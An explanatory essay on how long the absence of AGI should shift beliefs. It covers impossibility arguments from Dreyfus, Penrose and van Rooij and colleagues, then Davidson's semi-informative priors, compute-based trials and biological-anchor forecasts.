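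It makes sense, then, to treat the long absence of AGI first as evidence that AGI is hard to build. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a LessWrong post whose author expected AGI within a decade or two, argues that there is probably no easy path to AGI, because thousands of people have worked on AI for decades without producing it. Even the easiest path might require vast resources. The post suggests that AGI might need as much computation or data as evolution used, which could take centuries to obtain.

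A commenter in the 2011 thread was readier to consider impossibility, and would start to think that sceptics like the physicist Roger Penrose had a point after fifty more years without human-like AI, unless there was an obvious outside cause such as the collapse of civilisation. In 2061, the probability that AGI is possible would still be 0.78 on the thread's even spread and 0.55 on the narrow normal curve. Whether fifty years is long enough to justify the commenter's doubt depends on how firmly they expected AGI in that time.

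### Rules, insight and the brain

The absence of AGI so far supports every argument that AGI is impossible equally, whether the argument is good or bad. On the even spread, the years without AGI from 2000 to 2026 multiply the odds that it is impossible by 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any further support has to come from the arguments themselves, some of which also imply limits that can be checked against what AI does.

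The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that neither can be fully written down as rules. He was criticizing the AI of his day, which mostly used explicit rules and symbols. He relied heavily on the field's pattern of early success followed by stagnation. Such evidence about the pace of progress is more informative than the absence of AGI alone, but it can reverse if progress picks up.

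Hubert Dreyfus was scornful of chess programs, but he lost to one in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion thirty years later. Today's language models also cope with much of the ambiguity and context that he thought would defeat computers. But they learned to do so from examples, not from rules written by programmers, so he may have been right about the rule-based method he was attacking. The failure of rule-based AI to reach AGI fits his view well, but it is weak evidence about systems built in another way.

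Penrose's argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable under those rules. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can still see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist of following such rules, and no computer program can reproduce it. The usual reply is that people can see the statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that we could know the rules behind our own reasoning to be consistent.

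The strength of this argument doesn't depend on how long people have been trying to build AGI. It also makes few predictions that AI could disprove, because Gödel's theorem does not stop a computer from finding any proof that mathematicians can write out from accepted axioms. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is therefore compatible with the argument. But the score makes the argument matter less for AGI as Davidson defines it, since a machine can evidently do a lot of research-level mathematics without whatever Penrose thinks it lacks. The thread's commenter also read Penrose as allowing that a suitable quantum computer could mimic a conscious being. If so, the argument does not rule out every kind of machine.

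Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) summarises the argument of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Landgrebe and Smith argue there that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the brain in software, which would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. In their view, the brain is a complex system, so its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They conclude that no such model is possible.

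Rapaport replies that this shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. The book says that complex systems fail the conditions for any "known type" of model, but it does not prove that no other types are possible. He also denies that AGI needs an emulation, which would copy the brain's inner workings. A simulation, which only has to produce suitable outputs, could be enough, and it would not have to be perfect. Self-driving cars, for example, would be worth having if they caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if they caused some new kinds.

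The second of these replies seems to me the stronger one in substance, because it doesn't depend on mathematics that nobody has invented yet.

 

We would expect AGI to be absent under both the strict version of the argument and Rapaport's weaker one, so its absence can't decide between them. Progress in language is a better test. Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and hold that there is no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training material for it. Yet developers trained GPT-4.5 on sampled text, and it passed for human in conversation more often than real people did. Either that counts as mastery and AI has passed the limit, or the book's claim needs a stricter test of mastery than this kind of conversation.

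### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they allow that AGI is possible in principle. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly get there by learning from data. "Intractable" here means that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

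Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw perfect examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation, B(s) is the set of things a human might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

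The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, where the task is to tell two cases apart from samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and one of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed earlier that this problem is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. Whether it scored above chance would indicate which case was true. She therefore can't have such a method, because no fast method can tell the cases apart.

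Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to the word "distribution". The samples come from human behaviour in the discussion, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources with patterns that no learner could find. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players mostly make legal moves, for example), so a method could learn it while failing on arbitrary data. The proof establishes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

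Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it over a decade ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for learning methods' built-in biases towards some patterns over others, which can make a particular problem much easier. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning can produce AGI.

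Gyges makes a looser version of the objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*. The 2024 paper estimates that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, and Gyges answers that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible program would evaluate. The paper's reasoning would also imply that phone autocorrect could not work. This is a fair reply to the estimate, but the theorem relies on Hirahara's result, not on counting, so Guerzhoy's objection is the one that addresses the theorem directly.

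van Rooij and colleagues do appeal to what has happened so far. They say that the infeasibility of AGI fits well with the shortage of good training data and with the way AI systems stop looking human under rigorous testing. They also say that impressive systems are consistent with the theorem, because such systems are "decoys" that still go wrong in exponentially many situations. The continued absence of AGI helps their view a little, as it helps any view on which AGI is far off. But if they count failures in testing as support, successes in testing have to count against them.

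Strictly speaking, no existing system could refute the theorem, because it concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Its application to real AI is easier to check. If learning from human data could not beat chance on anything as complex as a conversation, language models should not be able to hold one, but they can. They do make errors that people would not, and whether those errors keep shrinking on longer and more varied tasks will be better evidence on van Rooij and colleagues' claim than another year without AGI.

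## Estimating the yearly chance of AGI from years of failure

The forecaster who has promised AGI in "about twenty years" since 1956 assumes a yearly chance of 5%, however many years pass without it. Most people don't know the yearly chance and want to use the years of failure to help estimate it. Davidson's 2021 study is the fullest attempt to do this. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, reporting the resources spent on AI research and the fact that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

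### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar problem, in which an observer who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that beforehand every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the next trial succeeds after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a result called the rule of succession. This is the fraction of successes the observer would have if they had also seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

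Davidson applies the rule to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial. From the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 trials and no successes, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036 is therefore 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance that it does.

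However, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The 20% figure is too high for the same reason. Laplace's rule counts only the years of failure as evidence against AGI arriving next year, but people also know that very ambitious research projects rarely finish quickly.

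The early forecasts also depend on the length of each trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and over 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters much less by 2020, since 768 failed months also give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Still, a method whose forecasts for the 1950s vary so much with trial length needs to be fixed.

### Four inputs and a formula

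Davidson also assumes a fixed but unknown chance of success per trial, but turns the choices implicit in Laplace's rule into four explicit inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt. Laplace's rule, as applied above, sets these to 1/2, 1, 1956 and one calendar year.

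Laplace's two imaginary days now become vN imaginary trials, of which v succeeded. After n real failures there are v successes in vN + n trials. The expected chance of success in the next trial, written E(p), is that fraction:

E(p) = v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

While n/v is much smaller than N, the estimate depends mainly on what the person believed at the start, but once n/v is much larger than N, it depends mainly on the failures.

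Davidson's central choice is N = 300 with one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The same cancelling as before gives a 363/379 chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036, and so a 4.2% chance of success by then.

If AGI is still absent at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/370, and the chance by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The chance by 2036 has fallen almost entirely because ten years are left instead of sixteen. Over sixteen years, from 2027 to 2042, the chance is still 4.2%. After the six extra failures, the forecaster gives the same chances as someone who had seen only 64 failures but started with N = 306.

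The number of virtual successes represents how sure someone is about the difficulty of AGI. Suppose a person starts with an estimate of 1/100 a year and then sees 50 years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/600, which might suit someone who thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the first change far too large and the second too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1, which give 1/200 and 1/150. That preference is a judgement about what feels reasonable, but the choice within this range makes little difference here. With a starting estimate of 1/300 a year, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 2020 forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

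The start date has a similarly small effect. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 3.1%. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, which makes the period before 1956 equivalent to about 139 modern years of trying. Counting every year equally would lower the chance to 0.2%.

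Because the division of time into trials is arbitrary, he chooses the first-trial probability by considering how likely AGI is over a long period. With yearly trials, N = 300 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of research. With monthly trials, the same 25% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600, and the forecast for 2036 is still 4.2%.

This largely answers a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a later explainer of the method. The commenter called the method useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Using the method requires a view about the first fifty or hundred years, though not about 1957 in particular, and it is fair to ask where that view could come from.

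### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability, 1/N, from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the first k years is k/(N + k − 1), so a belief about how often such projects succeed within a given time determines N. For example, a 50% chance within fifty years gives a first-trial probability of about 1/50.

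| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Weight he gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
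| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists eleven scientific and technological achievements for the first class, with a median completion time of 75 years. His shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* includes powered flight, which went from no sustained, controlled flights before 1900 to a moon landing in 1969, and nuclear physics, which went from ignorance of the strong nuclear force in 1930 to the atom bomb in 1945. He picked these cases because they succeeded, so they make research look more reliable than it is, and he tries to allow for this in his cautious estimate.

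The second class has only two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two such events in 10,000 years would suggest a chance of 1/5000 a year. Davidson instead assumes that such an event is more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the chance for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one possible transformative technology, so its chance must be lower than this total.

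The third class checks the method. If every ambitious technology under development received a generous first-trial probability, the method would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The fourth class is unsolved conjectures, each of which has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year, according to the research group AI Impacts. This class has the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

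He settles on 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers of the study proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Someone who groups AGI with immortality will choose a much lower number than someone who groups it with powered flight, and the failures since 1956 can't show which grouping is right.

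The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the 2020 forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Davidson suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century but leaves this for future research, so the study offers no evidence that the method's forecasts are accurate.

Judgements this rough may also fail to distinguish between easier and harder versions of AGI. Someone who had used 1/300 for the weak kind of AGI from the earlier example would have given it a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, the same as for AGI in Davidson's sense, although only the weak kind has arrived.

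Davidson considers the objection that the same reasoning could make absurd events look likely, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would be very different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for centuries without finding it, and it may well be impossible, whereas humans show that general intelligence is possible.

### Reweighting rival rules

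Each choice of the four inputs gives a different rule for updating on failure. Davidson isn't sure which rule is right, so he divides his weight among several and then reweights them by their survival probabilities, as the onlooker did with Early and Late. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the survival probability after n failures is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1). After 64 failures this is 12% for a first-trial probability of 1/10, 61% for 1/100 and 94% for 1/1000. A person who gave the three equal weight in 1956 should have given them about 7%, 36% and 56% by the end of 2020. Their chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if they had kept the weights equal.

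He at first thought this reweighting was optional, but an example with a button changed his mind. Alex is 50% sure that each press of the button has an even chance of making a pop, and 50% sure that the button never makes one. If Alex never changes these weights, each press gets a 25% chance of a pop, which makes the chance of at least one pop in three presses 58%. This contradicts Alex's 50% confidence that there will never be a pop, which allows at most a 50% chance of one. Someone could exploit the contradiction by offering Alex a series of bets.

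Davidson gives an initial weight of 10% to 20% to the rival hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If this hypothesis starts at 20% and the 1/300 rule gets the rest, its probability rises to 23% by the end of 2020, and the same calculation gives 24% by the end of 2026. Including it lowers the probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, from 4.2% to 3.2%.

His overall estimates combine all these elements. He chose the weights by intuition.

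| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Share of weight on a late start-time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on trials counted in research effort or computing power | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
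| Chance of AGI by 2100, as of 2020 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate is about double the 4% obtained by counting only calendar years, because research effort and computing power were growing fast, and counting them gives more trials per year.

### Whether the failures make AGI soon unlikely

Researchers' long failure to build AGI is weaker evidence against its arriving soon than many people argue. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 tend to rule out probabilities above 15% for AGI by 2036, but do not justify probabilities below 5%. Anyone whose estimate is much lower than 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard before research began, or must be relying on evidence other than the failures.

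We can check this by comparing the forecasts with what they would have been if nobody had yet failed.

| First-trial probability | Chance in sixteen years, before any failures | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
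| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Sixty-four years of failure hardly change the forecast of a sceptic who began at 1/1000, because that person already expected to wait about a thousand years. An optimist who began at 1/2 has to give up most of their confidence but still ends at 20%. If the optimist also counts the efforts since 5000 BC, weighted for progress, the forecast falls only to between 5% and 7%.

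These figures support his conclusion, though the 5% threshold is only rough, because his own rule with 1/300 starts just above 5% and ends just below it.

An important exception to his conclusion is that failures alone can produce a very low forecast if the forecaster initially thought AGI might be impossible. Suppose the optimist at 1/2 had given that a 20% chance. After 64 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible is 94%, and the forecast for 2036 is about 1%. A less extreme optimist, who began at 1/10 with the same 20%, ends with a 67% probability that AGI is impossible and a 5.9% forecast, which is lower than that of someone who began at 1/50.

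Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20. This argument is slightly circular, because he rejects some starting views on the grounds that the failures would change them too much, then finds that the failures don't change the remaining views very much. He is open about adjusting inputs and outputs until they fit, and his reference classes also support low values. But someone who believed in 1956 that AGI was probably a decade away, and who took seriously the chance that it was impossible, can't use his conclusion to avoid a large loss of confidence.

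### When AGI takes several steps

The most obvious objection to the method is that AI research is not a series of separate attempts, each with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson discusses this at length in his reply to two of the study's reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

One of his answers is to start the count later, once researchers had enough time to make success possible. He admits this is crude, because the chance would not suddenly jump from zero. A better answer is to model AGI as several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty and first-trial probability. AGI arrives when the last is complete.

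Suppose there are two. To keep the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of completing both in the first year is then 1 in 10,000, which is much more believable than 1 in 300. Each has a 39% chance of being complete after 64 years and a 45% chance after 80, so the chance that both are complete is 15% by 2020 and 20% by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is

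(0.200 − 0.154) / (1 − 0.154) = 5.4%

The one-step version gave 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for a hundred achievements. Requiring more steps raises the forecast here because Davidson holds the hundred-year total fixed, so any probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. From the end of 2026, the two-step model gives 3.4% by 2036, compared with 2.6%.

He also simulated a model in which the steps must be completed one after another, at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays below that of the one-step model for about fifty years and then overtakes it, but the two stay within a factor of two. He argues from these comparisons that his results depend on the inputs rather than on the assumption of a constant chance. One can also set aside the idea of trials and treat the formula as a direct statement of how long AGI might take. He grants that the argument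 is inconclusive and that other models might differ more.

The models agree only because the number of remaining steps is unknown. In all of them, just one step might have remained in 2020. Davidson considers the case where someone claims to know more by giving each step Laplace's generous 1/2 and supposing that a specific number were still incomplete after 64 years.

| Steps known to remain in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
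|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Someone who is sure that three independent breakthroughs are missing can therefore reach a forecast below 1% without thinking that any of them is especially hard. But the forecast is that low mostly because the breakthroughs are assumed to be independent. In this model, even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 steps, those successes would be no reason for optimism about the last three. That is hard to believe when one method, training large neural networks, has brought progress in language, mathematics and programming. If the same advance could supply two of the missing steps, multiplying their separate chances underestimates the chance of AGI.

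### Leaving out progress

Davidson excludes evidence such as the number of steps left, so the person he imagines in isolation since 1956 doesn't know whether AI can play chess. Davidson accepts that for some people this evidence is the most important, and offers his result as a starting point that they should adjust.

At the time of writing, Davidson thought his estimates for the next few years were too high, because AI systems were not close to running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. He suggested correcting for this by counting some future years as failures in advance. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. He finds that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 roughly halves the estimate.

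The first of these corrections is now a fact for anyone who agrees that AGI is still absent, but the reason he gave for making it has weakened. Someone who came out of isolation in 2026 and estimated a 1/370 chance of AGI in the following year would have good reason to raise that estimate after reading the flawed but original economics paper that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Ethan Mollick.

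## Counting computing power and research effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort. In 1965 a small number of people worked on AI, with machines far weaker than a modern phone, but counting by calendar year gives their failure to build AGI the same weight as a whole industry's failure in 2025. Davidson therefore repeats his forecast with two other kinds of trial, one based on researchers' time and the other on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system.

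### Trials as percentage increases

In the researcher version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. Davidson uses percentages because his uncertainty about how much work AGI needs covers several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts for as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He justifies this with a model of research from the economist Charles Jones:

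Ȧ = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Davidson assumes φ is below 1, because research fields have generally needed ever more people to keep up the same percentage growth. If each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then each 1% rise in total research does too.

Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year. Davidson estimates from the growth in published papers that AI research grows by about 11% a year, which gives between ten and eleven trials in both 1965 and 2025. 2025 would have more trials than 1965 only if growth had sped up, or if we counted each researcher-year as a trial. With the second method, sixty years of 11% growth would give 2025 about 500 times as many trials as 1965.

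Davidson's forecast still rises, because AI research has grown faster than most fields. He assumes that the calendar-year forecast suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. At 11%, AI research has about two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. With his usual starting chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the calendar-year figure. The extra failures lower the chance per trial, but the extra future trials raise the overall probability by more. The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives 5% by 2036, compared with 2.6% for calendar years.

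In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a single system. This growth has sped up. Davidson starts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute rose by nearly 18 orders of magnitude over those 64 years, an average of 64 trials a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The largest run therefore grew about 1,700-fold in the five years after GPT-3, or roughly 150 trials a year. The gap between the number of trials in 1965 and in 2025 is probably wider than these averages suggest, because much of the growth in spending came after 2012.

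| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036, as of 2020. The central 15% for compute averages four ways of setting the first-trial probability, which give between 11% and 22%. Three rely on biology, and the fourth converts research into compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency, while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson infers that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute.

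A late start-time matters more here than it did with calendar years, because many more trials have failed. Suppose a forecaster begins with a chance of 1/100 and thinks AI research grows by 16% a year. Counting from 1956, the failures equal about 226 ordinary years and the forecast for 2036 is 15%. Counting from 2000 reduces the failures to about 70 years and raises the forecast to 25%. Whether to exclude the earlier failures depends on whether anyone in 1970 could have built AGI on the computers of the time.

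### From running a brain to training one

A training run that fails to produce AGI is more specific evidence than a year without AGI. It counts against every hypothesis that implies a run of that size, with those methods, should have been enough. The absence of AGI can therefore rule out estimates of how much compute AGI needs, starting with the lowest.

Earlier forecasters looked at the speed of computers instead of the size of training runs. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 operations a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10^16 and expected human-level AI by 2029. High-end graphics cards now perform around 10^14 operations a second, as Moravec predicted, but AGI has not arrived. This rules out the view that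 AGI follows as soon as researchers can afford a computer as fast as a brain. Davidson estimates that a billion dollars could have bought one in about 2000. Kurzweil's forecast is not ruled out, because it allowed extra time for software and still has three years to run.

The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the same puzzle in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. A human-level AI might need 10^16 FLOP a second, and a Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that. Alexander's explanation is that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years.

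Forecasters therefore turned to the computation that went into producing human intelligence. These estimates are known as biological anchors, and Davidson uses three:

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Compute | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain debugging | Running a brain-sized AI for two weeks to find its faults | 10^21 FLOP | No chance of AGI below this |
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity up to the age of 30 | 10^24 FLOP | 50% chance of AGI by this point |
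| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10^41 FLOP | 50% chance of AGI by this point |

The first two follow from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP a second would match the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor had nearly reached its halfway point by 2020, so AGI's absence counts heavily against it. The evolution anchor, which Davidson combines with a start at 10^21 FLOP, had barely been tested by then. With equal weight on low and high spending, the evolution anchor therefore gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 12% for the lifetime anchor, even though the evolution anchor requires far more compute.

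Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the time, built her 2020 forecast on a similar set of anchors, but she gave less weight to the lifetime anchor in advance because if so little compute were enough, someone would probably have managed it already. At GPT-3's prices, 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $15 million, which a large company could easily afford. But nobody had yet tried a training run that large, and GPT-3 used only about a third as much compute, so her discount was a guess about how such a run would turn out. Anyone who starts from her discounted figures should also avoid subtracting the failures before 2020 again.

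Grok 4 has since been trained with about 500 times the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, and AGI is still absent. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that a human lifetime is nonetheless a much better comparison for training than evolution is, and likens the genome to the programmer's code. On that view, 10^24 FLOP could be plenty with the right code, and the failed runs show only that nobody has it.

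### An even spread over orders of magnitude

Davidson also tries a model with an upper limit. He assumes that AGI almost certainly needs more than 10^21 FLOP and very probably less than 10^41, and he treats the 20 orders of magnitude in between as equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). He reserves 20% for requirements above 10^41, which leaves 80% for the 20 orders, or 4% each.

This is the search for the letter in the desk again, with twenty drawers instead of eight. If i orders of magnitude have passed without AGI, the chance that the next one is enough is

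0.04 / (1 − 0.04i) = 1 / (25 − i)

As with the drawers, this chance rises with each failure, whereas under the rule of succession it falls. When matched to the evolution anchor's 50% chance over the same 20 orders of magnitude, that rule gives the next order a chance of 1/(21 + i) after i failures.

| Largest run so far (FLOP) | Orders passed | Next order, even spread | Next order, rule of succession | AGI needs over 10^41 FLOP, even spread |
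|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 2.5 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5.7 | 5.2% | 3.7% | 26% |
| 10^31 | 10 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 33% |
| 10^36 | 15 | 10% | 2.8% | 50% |
| 10^40 | 19 | 17% | 2.5% | 83% |

The two models agree closely at GPT-3's size but differ by a factor of nearly seven at 10^40 FLOP because of the upper limit. For someone who believes in the limit, each failure should raise the estimated chance that the next run succeeds, at least until the possibility that the limit is wrong outweighs this effect.

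The starting value in Davidson's calculation is slightly off. In the notes to his study, on the Open Philanthropy site, he writes that GPT-3 had already ruled out 2.7 orders of magnitude, but also that it used about 300 times the starting compute, which is 2.5 orders. The error hardly matters, because the chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude is between 4.4% and 4.5% either way.

The spending forecast has been less accurate. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run would grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036, which gave a 15% chance of AGI. Grok 4 had covered 3.2 of those orders by mid-2025, so almost all the growth behind that 15% has happened eleven years early without producing AGI. A forecaster who still accepts the model should now give a 17% chance of AGI over the next 3.3 orders. Larger runs since Grok 4 wouldn't change this much, since one ten times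 its size would raise the chance for the following order only from 5.2% to 5.5%.

The upper limit has a much bigger effect, and it is hard to defend. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on LessWrong, points out that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate. It argues that what happened inside individual worms had no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method which produces such a number deserves little trust elsewhere. Removing the worms would lower the limit by only about one order of magnitude. But the estimate also leaves out the animals' environments, and simulating those could add many orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI in the next order of magnitude after Grok 4 would be 15% with a limit of 10^31, but 3% with a limit of 10^51.

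The post's deeper objection, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that averaging several guesses helps only if the guesses have some connection to the truth. Elimination has the same limit, because failed training runs can shift weight from one anchor to another but can't add the right hypothesis if nobody has listed it.

### Better algorithms change what a failed run rules out

The desk comparison also assumes that the letter stays in one place. In AI, the compute requirement falls as researchers find ways to get the same result with less. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 2021 tested only the methods of 2021. If AGI needed 10^27 FLOP with those methods but needs only 10^24 with the methods of 2026, a run of the same size could now produce AGI even though the earlier one did not.

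One remedy is to measure every training run in effective compute, the amount that would have given the same performance with the methods of some fixed year. A run that uses twice the compute and methods twice as efficient then counts as four times larger. This requires an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and Cotra's was badly wrong. Her main source was the same OpenAI study of image recognition, which implied that the compute needed for a given result halved about every sixteen months. She assumed that the compute needed for AGI would halve more slowly, only every few years.

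Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces much of the forecast's error to its estimate of growth in effective compute. It draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which checked Davidson's later model of AI progress against Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the yearly growth.

Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, halving every fourteen months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20, while halving every five months would reduce it by a factor of about 4,000.

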